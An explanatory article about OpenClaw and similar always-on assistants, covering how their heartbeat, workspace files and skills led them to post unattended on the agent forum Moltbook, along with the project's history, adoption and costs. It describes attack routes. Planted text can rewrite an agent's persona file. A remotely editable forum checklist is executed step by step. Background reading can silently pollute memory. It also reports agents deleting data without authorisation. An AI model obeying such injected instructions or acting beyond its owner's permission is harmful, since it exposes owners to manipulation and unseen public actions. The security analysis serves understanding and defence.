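# OpenClaw and other always-on personal assistants as posters on AI agent forums

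## What is an always-on assistant, and what does it do on an agent forum?

An always-on assistant, or assistant agent, is a program that lets a language model use tools and act on its owner's behalf over days or months, usually through an ordinary chat app. The owner installs, configures and pays for it. It keeps running after a conversation ends and can start work when nobody has written to it, unlike a chatbot, which produces text when somebody types. The best-known example is OpenClaw, an open-source program that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025.

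In late January 2026, owners began sending these assistants to Moltbook, a discussion site that reserves posting for AI agents. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported that the homepage listed 32,912 agents and 22,046 comments two days after launch. The assistants read threads, commented and posted, often with nobody watching. Explaining where any one comment came from requires some knowledge of the software, most of which is simpler than the results suggest.

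### From a language model to an agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a plausible continuation. On its own it can only produce text, so it cannot open a web page, send an email or check the time.

Developers get around this with tool calls. As freeCodeCamp's *How to build and secure a personal AI agent with OpenClaw* explains, the model outputs a structured request to run a particular tool with particular parameters. The software around the model intercepts the request, runs the tool, and returns the result to the model as text. To read a web page, for instance, the model writes a download command, and the software runs it and adds the page's contents to the model's input. The model then either requests another tool or writes a reply.

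That cycle is the main part of the agent loop. OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, a page of the project's documentation, describes the full sequence: a message comes in, the software assembles the context, the model runs, tools execute, and the software sends a reply and saves the session. One incoming message can trigger dozens of tool calls before the reply.

"Context" here means all the text the model has to work with at that moment, including the instructions, the notes, the recent conversation and whatever the tools have returned. The context window is the limit on how much text that can be. Conversations do not change the model itself, so it can use what it read on Monday in a conversation on Tuesday only if the software adds that text to its context again.

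These assistants therefore keep what they need to remember in files. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes several assistants that a research group at Northeastern University runs. When the assistants needed email, they installed and configured a bridge to Proton Mail, then wrote down the entire setup so they would still have it after a reboot. The lab summarizes the principle as "If it's not in a file, it didn't happen." Other assistants of this type work the same way. In Hermes, a rival to OpenClaw, a note saved during a conversation enters the model's standing instructions only from the next session onward, according to the manual page *Which File Does What?* by Nous Research.

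### The parts of OpenClaw

The **gateway** is the part of the assistant that runs continuously. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes it as one long-lived process per machine that holds all the connections to chat apps and passes messages between them and the model. It runs on the owner's computer or a rented server. The model usually runs elsewhere, at a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and the gateway sends it the assembled context with each request.

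**Chat channels** are the apps that owner and assistant use to talk to each other. In *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) count at least 15, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and Signal. They also note that OpenClaw stores its data locally, with no central server between the owner and the agent.

**Tools** let the assistant run commands, read and write files, control a web browser and call online services. An assistant with a command line can use any site that accepts requests from programs, so OpenClaw needed no special code for Moltbook, only a **skill**. A skill is a folder of instructions for a particular task, with a main file called SKILL.md. Willison describes a skill as a zip file of instructions with optional scripts.

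The **heartbeat** is a periodic wake-up, every 30 minutes by default, in which the assistant runs without a new message from its owner.

The **workspace** is the folder that holds the assistant's own files, all of them plain text. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists the standard ones, and these matter most for what an assistant posts:

| File | What it holds | When the model gets it |
|---|---|---|
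| AGENTS.md | Operating rules, including how to use memory | Start of every session |
| SOUL.md (the persona file) | Character, tone and limits | Every session |
| USER.md | Who the owner is and how to address them | Every session |
| HEARTBEAT.md (the local checklist) | What to check at each wake-up | At heartbeats |
| Daily notes | A log of each day | Today's and yesterday's, at session start |
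| MEMORY.md | Long-term notes worth keeping | Main private session, not group chats |

These files sit on the owner's disk, but the owner is not always their only author. *Autoreflection* (2026), a paper on how such agents use their own output as input, points out that the agent can edit its SOUL.md, and so can the helper agents it starts, its human owner, or an attacker who steers it with planted text. A persona file that began as three sentences from the owner may consist mostly of the assistant's additions a month later.

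OpenClaw has since changed part of this design. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, scheduled checks are now ordinary automation jobs with their own private notes, and the running program no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md. The forum posting of early 2026 happened under the older design.

### Moltbook

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026. Weidener and colleagues report that Schlicht has said his own OpenClaw agent built the site with no human-written code.

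As on Reddit, accounts post in topic groups, here called submolts, and other accounts comment and vote. Each account has a score called karma, which rises by one with every upvote and falls by one with every downvote (Wieczorek, 2026, *How do AI agents talk about science and research?*). There are submolts for philosophy, introductions, and affectionate stories about the agents' humans (m/blesstheirhearts). In m/todayilearned, Willison found an agent explaining how its owner had given it remote control of an Android phone, with a link to a setup guide. Willison thought the guide was really useful, but described much of the rest of the site as "science fiction slop".

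Agents post through a programming interface, or API, instead of clicking on a web page. An API is a set of web addresses where a program can send and receive structured data. The Decoder's *Moltbook is a human-free Reddit clone where AI agents discuss cybersecurity* notes that the visible website exists only for people to look at. Under the site's rules, people may only read.

The rule is hard to enforce because a request typed by a person can look identical to one sent by an agent. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a security review by the firm Wiz, whose researcher found no way to verify whether an agent or a person had made a given post. Later that month, Moltbook added a puzzle that language models solve faster than people do, but a person can still pass by giving the puzzle to a model.

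Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026 for an undisclosed sum. The site is still running.

### One visit, from wake-up to comment

Take an ordinary visit to Moltbook in early February 2026, while the owner is asleep. Some days earlier, the owner sent their assistant a one-line message with a link to Moltbook's skill file, and the assistant opened an account by following the instructions in it. The instructions also included adding an entry to the assistant's local checklist: if at least four hours have passed since the last Moltbook check, fetch the forum's own checklist and follow it.

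OpenClaw would not visit the forum without that entry. Its default *HEARTBEAT.md template* contains only two comment lines, and the program skips the wake-up when it finds nothing else in the file. Somebody has to arrange the visits, even if only by forwarding a link.

When the gateway's timer comes due, which can be at three in the morning, the gateway sends the model a message. Unless the owner has replaced it, the message is an instruction written by OpenClaw's developers: "Read HEARTBEAT.md if it exists", follow it strictly, and do not revive old tasks from earlier chats. OpenClaw's documentation specifies that this text goes in as the user message, where the owner's own messages normally arrive. The model also gets much the same instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that precedes every conversation, as the copy printed in *MacAgentBench* (2026) shows.

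The assistant receives AGENTS.md, SOUL.md and USER.md along with the message. By default, a heartbeat runs in the assistant's main session, the same one the owner chats in, so the assistant also receives the history of those chats. OpenClaw estimates the full history at around 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for a fresh session. Whatever the owner discussed with the assistant that evening is therefore probably still in the context window when the assistant prepares to write in public. MEMORY.md also belongs in the main session.

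The model reads the local checklist and finds the Moltbook entry. It looks up the time of its last visit in its memory files. More than four hours have passed, so it requests a download of the forum checklist.

The two checklists have nearly the same name, but HEARTBEAT.md is on the owner's machine and the forum's heartbeat.md is on Moltbook's server. Moltbook's operators can rewrite the forum's file at any time without touching owners' computers. *Form Without Function* (2026), which compared archived copies of the forum's instruction files, describes agents as executing the downloaded file step by step. Willison quickly saw the danger in this, since every visiting assistant depends on the site's owner staying honest and the site staying secure.

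Such a checklist can be quite specific. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran their own OpenClaw agents on Moltbook and wrote the local checklist themselves. It had seven steps, headed "Every session do ALL of these steps in order", and the first was to check notifications and reply to any comments on the agent's own posts. The agents woke every 20 minutes and ran about 400 sessions each in a week. An agent with such a checklist replies because replying is on the list, but it still has to come up with something to say.

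While the owner sleeps, the assistant on their machine requests recent posts, and Moltbook's server returns them as text. The context window now also contains text from strangers' agents. Suppose one thread is about assistants losing track of a task when the software condenses a long conversation. The model picks that thread and drafts a comment. The persona file, the private history, the posts it has just read, and the habits its maker trained into it all influence the wording. The assistant sends the draft to the API with its account's secret key, and the server accepts it, making the comment public before any person has read it.

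The assistant then records the time of the visit in its memory files, so that at its next wake-up it can tell when to go again. Since nothing needs the owner's attention, its final reply is a fixed acknowledgement, which the gateway discards. The owner wakes up to no new messages in the chat window, though a transcript of the session remains on the disk.

### Whose comment is it?

The same comment could have come about differently. The owner might have been awake and typed "go and say something about memory on Moltbook", or dictated the text. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, an early and widely read tour of the site, describes prompting that ranges from an open invitation to post about anything to exact wording. *Agents Unleashed*, an overview of the OpenClaw craze, adds the case where nobody prompts the agent and the descriptions its owner wrote in the default files are enough to make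 it act.

These cases can look identical on the forum. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that the files that would help tell them apart stay on private machines, which Moltbook cannot access. Even those files might not be enough, since none of them has to include what the agent likes to read or write about.

Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* says it can be impossible to tell whether a bot wrote a given post or a human heavily shaped it. It still concludes that bots probably wrote much of the site, partly because of the volume of posts and partly because Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, connected his own agent and got posts much like everyone else's. This is decent evidence about who wrote the sentences but weaker evidence about who was behind them, because an assistant can write every word of a comment that its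 owner ordered or that a line in the forum's checklist called for. For any comment on Moltbook, we therefore need to find out both who decided that it should be posted and who decided what it should say.

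## How did the autonomous agents of 2023 lead to OpenClaw, and who took it up?

The owners who sent assistants to Moltbook were using an idea that had become popular once before and then failed. In spring 2023, two open-source programs, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, let a language model pursue a goal through many steps without a person prompting each one. Toran Bruce Richards, a video game developer, released AutoGPT at the end of March, and Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, released BabyAGI within days. Both programs relied on OpenAI's models, the best of which, GPT-4, had come out about two weeks earlier.

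### How the 2023 agents worked, and why they stalled

A user started AutoGPT in a terminal window, gave the agent a name and a role, and typed up to five goals. Suppose one goal was to compare some headphones and save a report. The program then repeated a cycle:

1. It sent the model the goals, a list of available commands (search the web, read a page, write a file), notes from earlier steps, and a fixed request to choose the next command.
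2. The model replied in a set format: a thought, the reasoning behind it, a short plan, a criticism of its own work, and one command.
3. The program ran the command, added the result to the notes, and started again.

By default the user had to approve each command. An option called continuous mode removed the approvals.

BabyAGI worked through a to-do list. It called the model once to do the first task, again to write new tasks based on the result, and a third time to put the list in order. The original version had no tools, so for a task such as "contact three suppliers" it could only write text about contacting them.

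In 2026, the technical publisher O'Reilly wrote that AutoGPT's agents had got stuck in loops, made things up and run up bills, and that people had soon abandoned them. Much of the looping came from limited memory. GPT-4 could take in only about 8,000 tokens, or a few web pages, so the early steps dropped out of the context before the run ended. AutoGPT saved those steps in a vector database, which finds passages by similarity of meaning, and gave the model the closest matches. But in a search for headphones, the matches could all be about headphones without showing that the search was already done, so the model would often search again. The self-criticism did little to help, because the same model wrote it from the same incomplete text.

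Small errors also added up. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, and one wrong step ruins the run, then a run of 30 steps succeeds about one time in five. At 99% per step, it succeeds about three times in four, which is why modest improvements in models later made such a large difference. Even a stray bracket could waste a step, because the model had to write its command as text in an exact format. At OpenAI's prices of the time, a step that filled GPT-4's context cost about 25 cents, so an agent that got stuck in a loop for 100 such steps cost its user about $25. BabyAGI's task list might never empty, because finishing one task could add several more.

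Even when a run succeeded, AutoGPT stopped after saving the report to disk, and early versions cleared the memory store when the next run began. Neither program had a timer to start it again the next day or a way for its user to reach it from a phone.

### What had changed by late 2025

O'Reilly lists better models first among the reasons OpenClaw fared differently, because they could chain tools together, recover from errors and plan over several steps. Its examples, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both came out after OpenClaw had taken off. A fairer comparison is Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025. It could take in 200,000 tokens, about 25 times GPT-4's limit, at a sixth of GPT-4's price per input token. Anthropic had also trained it to make tool calls, so the software no longer had to extract commands from ordinary prose.

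Programmers were already benefiting from this through coding agents, which write and test software in a loop much like AutoGPT's. Steinberger was one of them. In a talk reported by the newsletter The AI Corner, he said he was running some agents one November night when he went to the kitchen for food and found he had no good way to prompt them from his phone. He had a model build a relay between WhatsApp and his Mac, which took about an hour. OpenClaw therefore grew out of coding agents more directly than out of AutoGPT, and it first added a chat channel to them.

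| | AutoGPT, spring 2023 | OpenClaw, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the model | A person launches a run with goals | A chat message, a timer or another incoming event |
| What happens at the end | The run stops | The gateway keeps running and waits |
| How the model requests a tool | Text in a set format, often malformed | Tool calls that the model's maker trained it to produce |
| Memory | A vector database, cleared between runs in early versions | Text files that carry over and that the owner can edit |
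| Where the person is | At a terminal window | In a chat app, or asleep |

O'Reilly points out that none of the pieces was new. Scheduled jobs and plug-ins are decades old. Less than a week after the forum opened, Binns (2026) similarly argued in *OpenClaw and Moltbook* that the agent and the forum felt newer than they were.

That seems right about the individual parts, but their combination mattered for what happened on Moltbook. Better models explain why the loop stopped failing, but not why an assistant would comment on a forum at three in the morning. AutoGPT with a 2025 model would have finished the headphone report and stopped. To visit a forum regularly, an assistant needed a timer and a place to record the time of its last visit, and OpenClaw had both.

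### Five names in ten weeks

Steinberger renamed the project four times between November and January, and published accounts disagree about the dates. The best evidence is the project's GitHub repository, which keeps a timestamped record of every past version of each file. In May 2026 Simon Willison (2026) used a script to list every title that the README, the project's front page, had carried.

| Date | Name | What the program was by then |
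|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Warelay | A command-line relay for WhatsApp |
| 3 December 2025 | CLAWDIS | A "WhatsApp Gateway for AI Agents"; Telegram followed on 8 December |
| 4 January 2026 | Clawdbot | A "Personal AI Assistant", the description in use since 19 December |
| 27 January 2026 | Moltbot | The same, after Anthropic's trademark complaint |
| 30 January 2026 | OpenClaw | The same |

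Clawd, a lobster character whose name is a pun on Anthropic's Claude, was Steinberger's own assistant and ran on the software that became OpenClaw. His post announcing the name OpenClaw, which OpenClaw hosts, dates Clawd to November 2025. OpenClaw's page of project lore dates the character to 25 November, when the software was still called Warelay. Many accounts, including O'Reilly's, say Steinberger published "Clawdbot" that month, but they seem to have confused the program with the assistant.

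The project's own records are also inconsistent about the name. Moltbot's *Changelog* (2026), a copy of the list of changes as it stood on 5 January, dates the "First Clawdbot release" to 19 December, but the README of that day was still titled CLAWDIS. The developers had evidently relabelled the older releases after the rename. Some timelines date the change to Clawdbot to 2 January. The README changed on 4 January, and that day's release marks the "completion" of the rename, so the work may well have begun a day or two earlier.

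The changelog also shows that the features important for forum posting arrived early. A heartbeat command with an adjustable interval appears in the entries for 25 to 28 November, the first week of the project. The gateway became central to the program on 19 December, and a system for installing skills followed on 21 December. When Moltbook opened on 28 January, people already had assistants that could wake at set intervals and learn to use a new site from a skill.

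Steinberger had also accidentally left his own assistant running unattended. In early January he put it on a public server on the chat service Discord, with a rule that it could make dangerous tool calls only at his request, and stayed up all night while strangers tried to break it. At seven in the morning he stopped the program and went to bed. But he had built the software to survive interruptions, as he told the audience of the talk in The AI Corner, so the assistant kept answering people. He woke ten hours later to about 800 messages, read through them and found that nothing bad had happened.

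Anthropic asked for a new name on 27 January. Supporters proposed hundreds of alternatives on Discord at five in the morning, and Moltbot won, because lobsters molt as they grow. (OpenClaw's lore page gives "OpenClaw" as that day's winner, but it also quotes Steinberger calling his assistant "openclaw" on 3 December, so somebody probably replaced the old names throughout.) Three days later Steinberger dropped Moltbot too, because it "never quite rolled off the tongue", and this time he checked for trademarks before renaming the project OpenClaw.

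### Counting stars, downloads and people

Most claims about OpenClaw's popularity are based on GitHub stars, which logged-in users give a project to bookmark it, show approval, or both. The counts below come from the project's own pages, first as Clawdbot and later as OpenClaw, and from three other sources. Willison (2026) provides the mid-February count. Two sites that track GitHub provide the others, Star History's *openclaw/openclaw* (2026) for May and Trendshift's *openclaw/openclaw* (2026) for November.

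| Date in 2026 | Stars | Average gain per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 31,795 | |
| 30 January | over 100,000 | at least 17,000 |
| 15 February | 196,000 | about 6,000 |
| 2 March | 247,000 | about 3,400 |
| 17 April | 359,370 | about 2,400 |
| 19 May | 372,800 | about 420 |
| 15 November | 394,500 | about 120 |

Steinberger dates the moment the project went viral to the night on Discord. *Agents Unleashed* traces the take-off to a late-January post on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. The star counts suggest that the mass audience came at the later date, since more than two thirds of the stars the project had on 30 January had arrived within the previous four days. The two renamings and Moltbook's launch happened that same week, so it's hard to say how much each contributed.

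Stars are a poor measure of how much a program is used, because people can star it without installing it and rarely remove the star after losing interest. A post of 30 October 2026, reproduced by Trendshift, lists AutoGPT at 187,000 stars, more than three years after most of its users had left. Stars can also miss growth. OpenClaw's count rose by less than 6% between May and November, although its weekly downloads reached a record during the summer.

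Download counts have different faults. According to The AI Corner, Steinberger said weekly downloads fell to a low of about 835,000 in May and later peaked at 4.7 million. The newsletter wrongly reported the peak as 4.7 million people. Most users install OpenClaw through npm, a public library of JavaScript programs, and npm counts every installation. Amplifying's *npm downloads*, a page that tracks coding agents, warns that a jump may come from a single automated system fetching a package thousands of times. Its example is OpenAI's Codex, whose daily installs rose from about 1 million to between 13 and 46 million during one week in May 2026 and then fell straight back.

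Updates inflate the download count further. OpenClaw reports in its post on version 2.0 that the project had shipped 106 releases in the 230 days before it, or about three a week, so an owner who installed every release was counted about three times a week. When OpenClaw announced its foundation, it wrote of "4.5 million new claws" a week. That figure is so close to the download peak that it probably counts downloads too.

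Some smaller figures count people who took part or copies that were running. Steinberger said in the same talk that more than 18,000 people had reported a problem or proposed a change to the code within eight months. The foundation counts nearly 30,000 sign-ups for its meetups, spread over 34 events in 16 countries. O'Reilly cites security researchers who found 135,000 copies of OpenClaw reachable from the open internet, which leaves out every copy behind a firewall. A reasonable guess from these figures is that the number of owners reached at least the low hundreds of thousands. It may have been several times higher, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

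There is no proper survey of who the users were. In the early months, OpenClaw suited people who were comfortable with a command line. O'Reilly's reviewer bought a Mac mini for it, connected it to work accounts, and had it write code and run daily team meetings. Freelancers and small businesses used it to look for customers. Steinberger told his less technical friends that it wasn't for them yet, and they got angry. One of the project's maintainers warned that it was too dangerous for anyone who couldn't run a command line. Plenty of people ignored such advice, and by the summer the foundation said that many users had never written a line of code.

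### Steinberger's move to OpenAI, and the foundation

On 14 February 2026, Steinberger announced that he would join OpenAI, turning down an offer from Meta. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that OpenClaw would "live in a foundation" and that OpenAI would continue to support it (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). In a post reproduced in *OpenClaw and OpenAI* (2026), Steinberger said he wanted to build an agent that "even my mum can use", which he thought would take access to the newest models and more work on safety. MacStories' *OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger Joins OpenAI* quotes him insisting that the program had to stay open source.

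The foundation was running by the summer as an American non-profit with ten full-time staff. OpenClaw names the University of Michigan as its largest donor and OpenAI as another major one. It says it aims to become "the Switzerland of AI", a neutral project that works with any company's model. That neutrality is clearly vulnerable, because Steinberger still makes the important technical decisions and also leads a team called Claw Labs inside OpenAI. The licence offers some protection, since it lets anyone copy the code and continue developing it without him.

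Dependence on Anthropic hurt the project first. Steinberger had tuned OpenClaw around the company's Opus models, and many owners ran their assistants on a flat-rate Claude subscription. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave him about 24 hours' notice that it would end this arrangement. An always-on assistant is expensive without a flat rate. At the default interval, its heartbeat wakes it 48 times a day. If each heartbeat reloads a chat history of 100,000 tokens, the assistant uses nearly 5 million tokens a day even if its owner types nothing. At Opus's list price of $5 per million input tokens, that costs about $24 a day, less any discount for repeated text.

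Steinberger blames the notice for the low point in May. It was probably a large part of the cause, but he also mentions a competitor that marketed heavily and made switching easy. The first wave of curiosity had passed by then too.

Other companies built on the program or sold versions of it. In February, the buyer of the web address ai.com, who had paid $70 million for it, advertised an easy and secure version of OpenClaw. Willison thought the offer looked like vaporware, because visitors could only reserve a name. The Information later described more substantial products from Nvidia, Perplexity and the startup Genspark, whose version ran the assistant on a rented virtual computer so that a mistake would do less damage to the owner's machine. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May his company was testing a desktop product based on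 it. Microsoft later announced Microsoft Scout, a line of always-on work agents that run on OpenClaw's code.

### Adoption and restrictions in China

Chinese developers adapted OpenClaw early. The gateway can work with many models and chat apps, so they connected it to DeepSeek's models and to messaging apps already used in China. Tencent, which runs the country's largest messaging app, and the AI company Z.ai both announced services based on OpenClaw. Investors looked for other companies that might profit and called this the "lobster trade".

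The industry ministry warned in February that badly configured open-source agents could expose users to attacks and data leaks, according to Open Source For You's *OpenClaw Remains Open Source Despite OpenAI Tie-Up*. In March the authorities restricted government agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks from running OpenClaw on office computers, citing unauthorised data deletion, leaks and excessive energy use. But in the same period, local governments in several technology and manufacturing centres announced measures to build an industry around the program.

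The restrictions covered state bodies and banks, so private owners and companies could continue, and Tencent did. By the summer it was paying full-time maintainers to work on OpenClaw's security and stability, and had set up a direct line between the project and its own security team for reporting vulnerabilities.

### Version 2.0

The foundation released OpenClaw 2.0 on 30 August 2026, after nearly seven weeks without a new version. By OpenClaw's count, the update had 933 contributors, 569 of them new, and included more than 16,000 pull requests (proposed changes to the code), about half of all those the project had ever accepted.

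Most of the work on version 2.0 went into making the program easier to start. The installer now looks for what an owner already has, such as a ChatGPT or Claude subscription or a model on the computer, and the owner finishes the setup in a conversation with the assistant. The old version had accumulated around 9,500 configuration options by Steinberger's count. Version 2.0 also brought a rebuilt browser app and shared sessions that let several people work with one assistant. The technology site The Register complained that installation was easier but security was not switched on by default.

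O'Reilly attributed OpenClaw's early success partly to its place inside chat apps, but the foundation now says most people first talk to it in the browser. Development has remained fast, with Trendshift counting 31,660 accepted pull requests in the 61 days to 15 November. OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) added full backups in October.

### The rivals of late 2026

Steinberger says he has counted 20 products that the press presented as an "OpenClaw killer". The most popular open-source one is Hermes, from Nous Research, which had 254,000 stars to OpenClaw's 392,000, according to the 30 October post. Others were designed to be smaller or safer. ZeroClaw, which had about 33,000 stars, is a lightweight assistant written in the programming language Rust. NanoClaw runs its agents in containers, which limit what a program can reach on the rest of the machine.

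Commercial assistants require no installation. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026 for its more expensive plans and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December. Fortune (December 2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*, reported that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through accounts the user connects. OpenAI gave no comparable count of users at launch.

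Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for the company's own agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, October 2026). The figure counts people who set up accounts, who may not use Muse every week, but it far exceeds any defensible estimate for OpenClaw in early 2026.

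## What wakes the assistant when its owner has not written?

The gateway can start the model when the owner writes, when a timer comes due, or when something happens elsewhere, such as an email arriving. Moltbook's instructions tied forum visits to one timer, the heartbeat.

### The heartbeat, step by step

OpenClaw's heartbeat runs every 30 minutes by default, or every hour for owners who connect to Anthropic through an account login instead of an API key, according to the documentation page *Heartbeat* (July 2026). Owners can change the interval or set it to zero to turn the heartbeat off.

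When the timer comes due, the gateway first checks whether to run the model. It skips the wake-up outside the owner's active hours and delays it if the assistant is busy. It also skips the wake-up if the checklist file is empty, but if the file is missing, the heartbeat goes ahead and the model decides what to do. An owner who deletes the file to stop forum visits will therefore keep paying for wake-ups and will give the assistant more freedom to choose what it does.

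The checklist can include tasks with their own intervals, in which case the gateway keeps track of the time and shows the model only the tasks that are due. Moltbook's entry left the timekeeping to the model, which had to compare the clock with the last visit in its notes. Suppose an assistant wakes on the hour and the half hour, and notes a visit at 3:02. At 7:00 only three hours and 58 minutes have passed, so an assistant that takes a four-hour rule literally waits until 7:30. (The version of the entry that *Form Without Function* quotes has 30 minutes in place of four hours.)

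If the run goes ahead, the gateway sends the heartbeat prompt. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), a copy of the documentation dated 7 January, shows an early default in which the instruction to read the checklist was followed by "Consider outstanding tasks. Checkup sometimes on your human". The later default drops both suggestions and has the model follow the checklist strictly. Owners can replace the prompt with their own.

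On a half-hourly heartbeat the model then has ten minutes to work through the checklist, unless the owner has set a different limit.

If nothing needs the owner's attention, the model should answer HEARTBEAT_OK. The gateway looks for that marker at the start or end of the reply, removes it, and discards the remaining text if it is 300 characters or fewer. If the remaining text is longer, or the marker is missing, the gateway treats the reply as an alert. So if an assistant visits a forum and accurately reports "Commented on a thread about memory. HEARTBEAT_OK", the owner will never receive the report.

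The default destination for an alert has changed between versions. In mid-January 2026 it was the last contact, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)*. By July alerts were not delivered by default, so the results of the assistant's work stayed inside the program. OpenClaw's *Configuration*, from the autumn, gives a third default, a direct message to the owner. It also warns that the "last contact" option follows the latest conversation, even if that was a group chat. Owners who want more detail can have the assistant send its reasoning with an alert. The browser app hides both the prompt and the bare acknowledgements, so most of what happens in a heartbeat is invisible in the chat window.

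Active hours are the simplest way to keep an assistant from posting at night. If an owner allows heartbeats only from 9:00 to 22:00 in their own time zone, for example, the gateway skips them from 22:00 until morning. No active hours are set by default. An owner who enters the same start and end time to mean "all day" will get no heartbeats at all, because the gateway treats that as a window of zero length.

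Owners can also choose a separate model for heartbeats, or have each heartbeat start in a fresh session without the chat history. Choosing a smaller model has caused problems, because after a heartbeat in the main session it can stay in use for the owner's next message, and the conversation may no longer fit in its context window.

### Cron jobs, incoming mail and messages from the owner

A cron job is a task that runs at a set time. The name comes from a scheduler that has been part of Unix since the 1970s. According to OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks*, the gateway stores these jobs on disk, so they survive a restart. A job can run once (for example, in 20 minutes), at a fixed interval, or on a calendar pattern such as seven o'clock every morning. Unless the owner asks for exact timing, the gateway staggers jobs that recur at the top of the hour over up to five minutes so they don't all start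 together.

OpenClaw's *Automation* recommends a cron job for a report due at exactly nine and a heartbeat for checking the inbox every half hour. A heartbeat can combine several checks in one run, and the assistant can use the recent conversation to judge what is urgent. An isolated cron job starts a new session each time, without that history, but the assistant still receives the persona file and other workspace files unless the owner leaves them out.

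Other programs can wake the assistant through a webhook, a web address on the gateway that accepts messages from anyone with a secret token. Gmail can send notices of new mail this way. In August 2026 the developers added a watcher for other mailboxes, which OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* describes as off by default. The watcher starts a restricted assistant that can read an incoming message but cannot send or change mail. The gateway can also run a small script as often as every 30 seconds and call the model only when the script finds a change, so the assistant can watch something closely without much expense.

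| What starts the run | When | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Private message from the owner | As soon as the gateway can handle it | Usually the main session |
| Heartbeat | About every 30 minutes | Main session, unless the owner isolates it |
| Cron reminder | At a set time, or at the next heartbeat after it | Main session |
| Isolated cron job | At a set time | A new session for every run |
| Webhook, including incoming mail | When the event arrives | Main session for a simple notice, a separate one for a full task |

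When the gateway checks whether a session has gone stale, it counts only messages from a person as activity. If the owner doesn't write for long enough, the session expires even though the heartbeat has kept running in it.

An owner could arrange forum visits through any of these routes. An assistant woken by an isolated cron job would write its comment without the evening's private conversation in its context window, while one woken by a heartbeat would normally have that conversation in context. Owners can also trigger a heartbeat immediately with a command.

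The August release turned both heartbeats and cron jobs into automations, so the distinction between them is now mostly historical. According to OpenClaw, setting up the current version creates a job named "Proactive check", which runs every 30 minutes in the main conversation and returns NO_REPLY when there is nothing to report. If the owner deletes the job, restarting does not bring it back.

### What a wake-up costs

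An always-on assistant on Opus cost about $24 a day in the spring. The same calculation works for any model and interval:

wake-ups per day × tokens per wake-up × price per token.

Anthropic's best public model costs $8 per million input tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, so a wake-up with the full chat history of 100,000 tokens costs 80 cents in input alone. An assistant that wakes every 30 minutes does this 48 times a day, for $38.40. At a four-hour interval, it wakes six times a day.

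The table compares this with a fresh session of 5,000 tokens and with two cheaper models. Anthropic charges $2 per million input tokens for Claude Sonnet 5, and Finout's *Anthropic API Pricing at a Glance (2026)* lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at 10 cents.

| Model and context | Every 30 minutes | Every four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, full history | $38.40 a day | $4.80 a day |
| Fable 5.2, fresh session | $1.92 | $0.24 |
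| Sonnet 5, full history | $9.60 | $1.20 |
| Haiku 5.5, full history | $0.48 | $0.06 |

Over a 30-day month the top row comes to about $1,150 or $144, which helps explain why owners lengthen the interval or pick a cheaper model. The interval that affects the bill is the time between heartbeats, so an owner who leaves it at 30 minutes and lets the assistant visit Moltbook every four hours still pays for 48 wake-ups a day, at least 42 of which don't involve the forum. Haiku's price is five times higher for prompts over 100,000 tokens, so a chat history that pushes prompts just past that limit raises the daily bill from 48 cents to about $2.40.

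These sums assume that the model reads its context and answers in a single request. A forum visit takes more requests, because the software resends the whole context with every tool result. A visit with ten tool calls, made one after another, takes 11 requests and costs $8.80 at Fable's full price.

Caching makes this much cheaper. Anthropic can keep a processed copy of text it has just received, and charges Fable users 20 cents per million tokens to reuse it. According to Anthropic, storing the copy for five minutes costs a quarter more than the normal input price. The first request of the visit then costs $1 and each of the ten others about two cents, for a total of roughly $1.20 plus the cost of any new text the tools bring in.

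A five-minute cached copy expires before the next heartbeat, but Anthropic also offers a one-hour copy for twice the normal input price. If every half-hourly wake-up reuses that copy, a day of simple wake-ups costs about $2.50. With four-hour intervals, the copy expires before each wake-up, so the day's six wake-ups cost $4.80. Waking the assistant more often can therefore be cheaper, but only if the start of the context stays exactly the same all day. Starting a fresh session is a safer way to save money for an owner who doesn't want to manage a cache.

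OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* recommends lighter models for routine jobs such as summaries and status checks. A lighter model is sensible for checking an inbox, but an assistant may use the same heartbeat to post in public. An owner can talk to an expensive model during the day while a much weaker one comments on Moltbook under the same name at night.

### How background reading reaches the owner's conversations

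If a heartbeat runs in the main session, the posts the assistant reads during it can still be in its context when the owner next writes. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether false claims picked up this way would affect the assistant's later advice.

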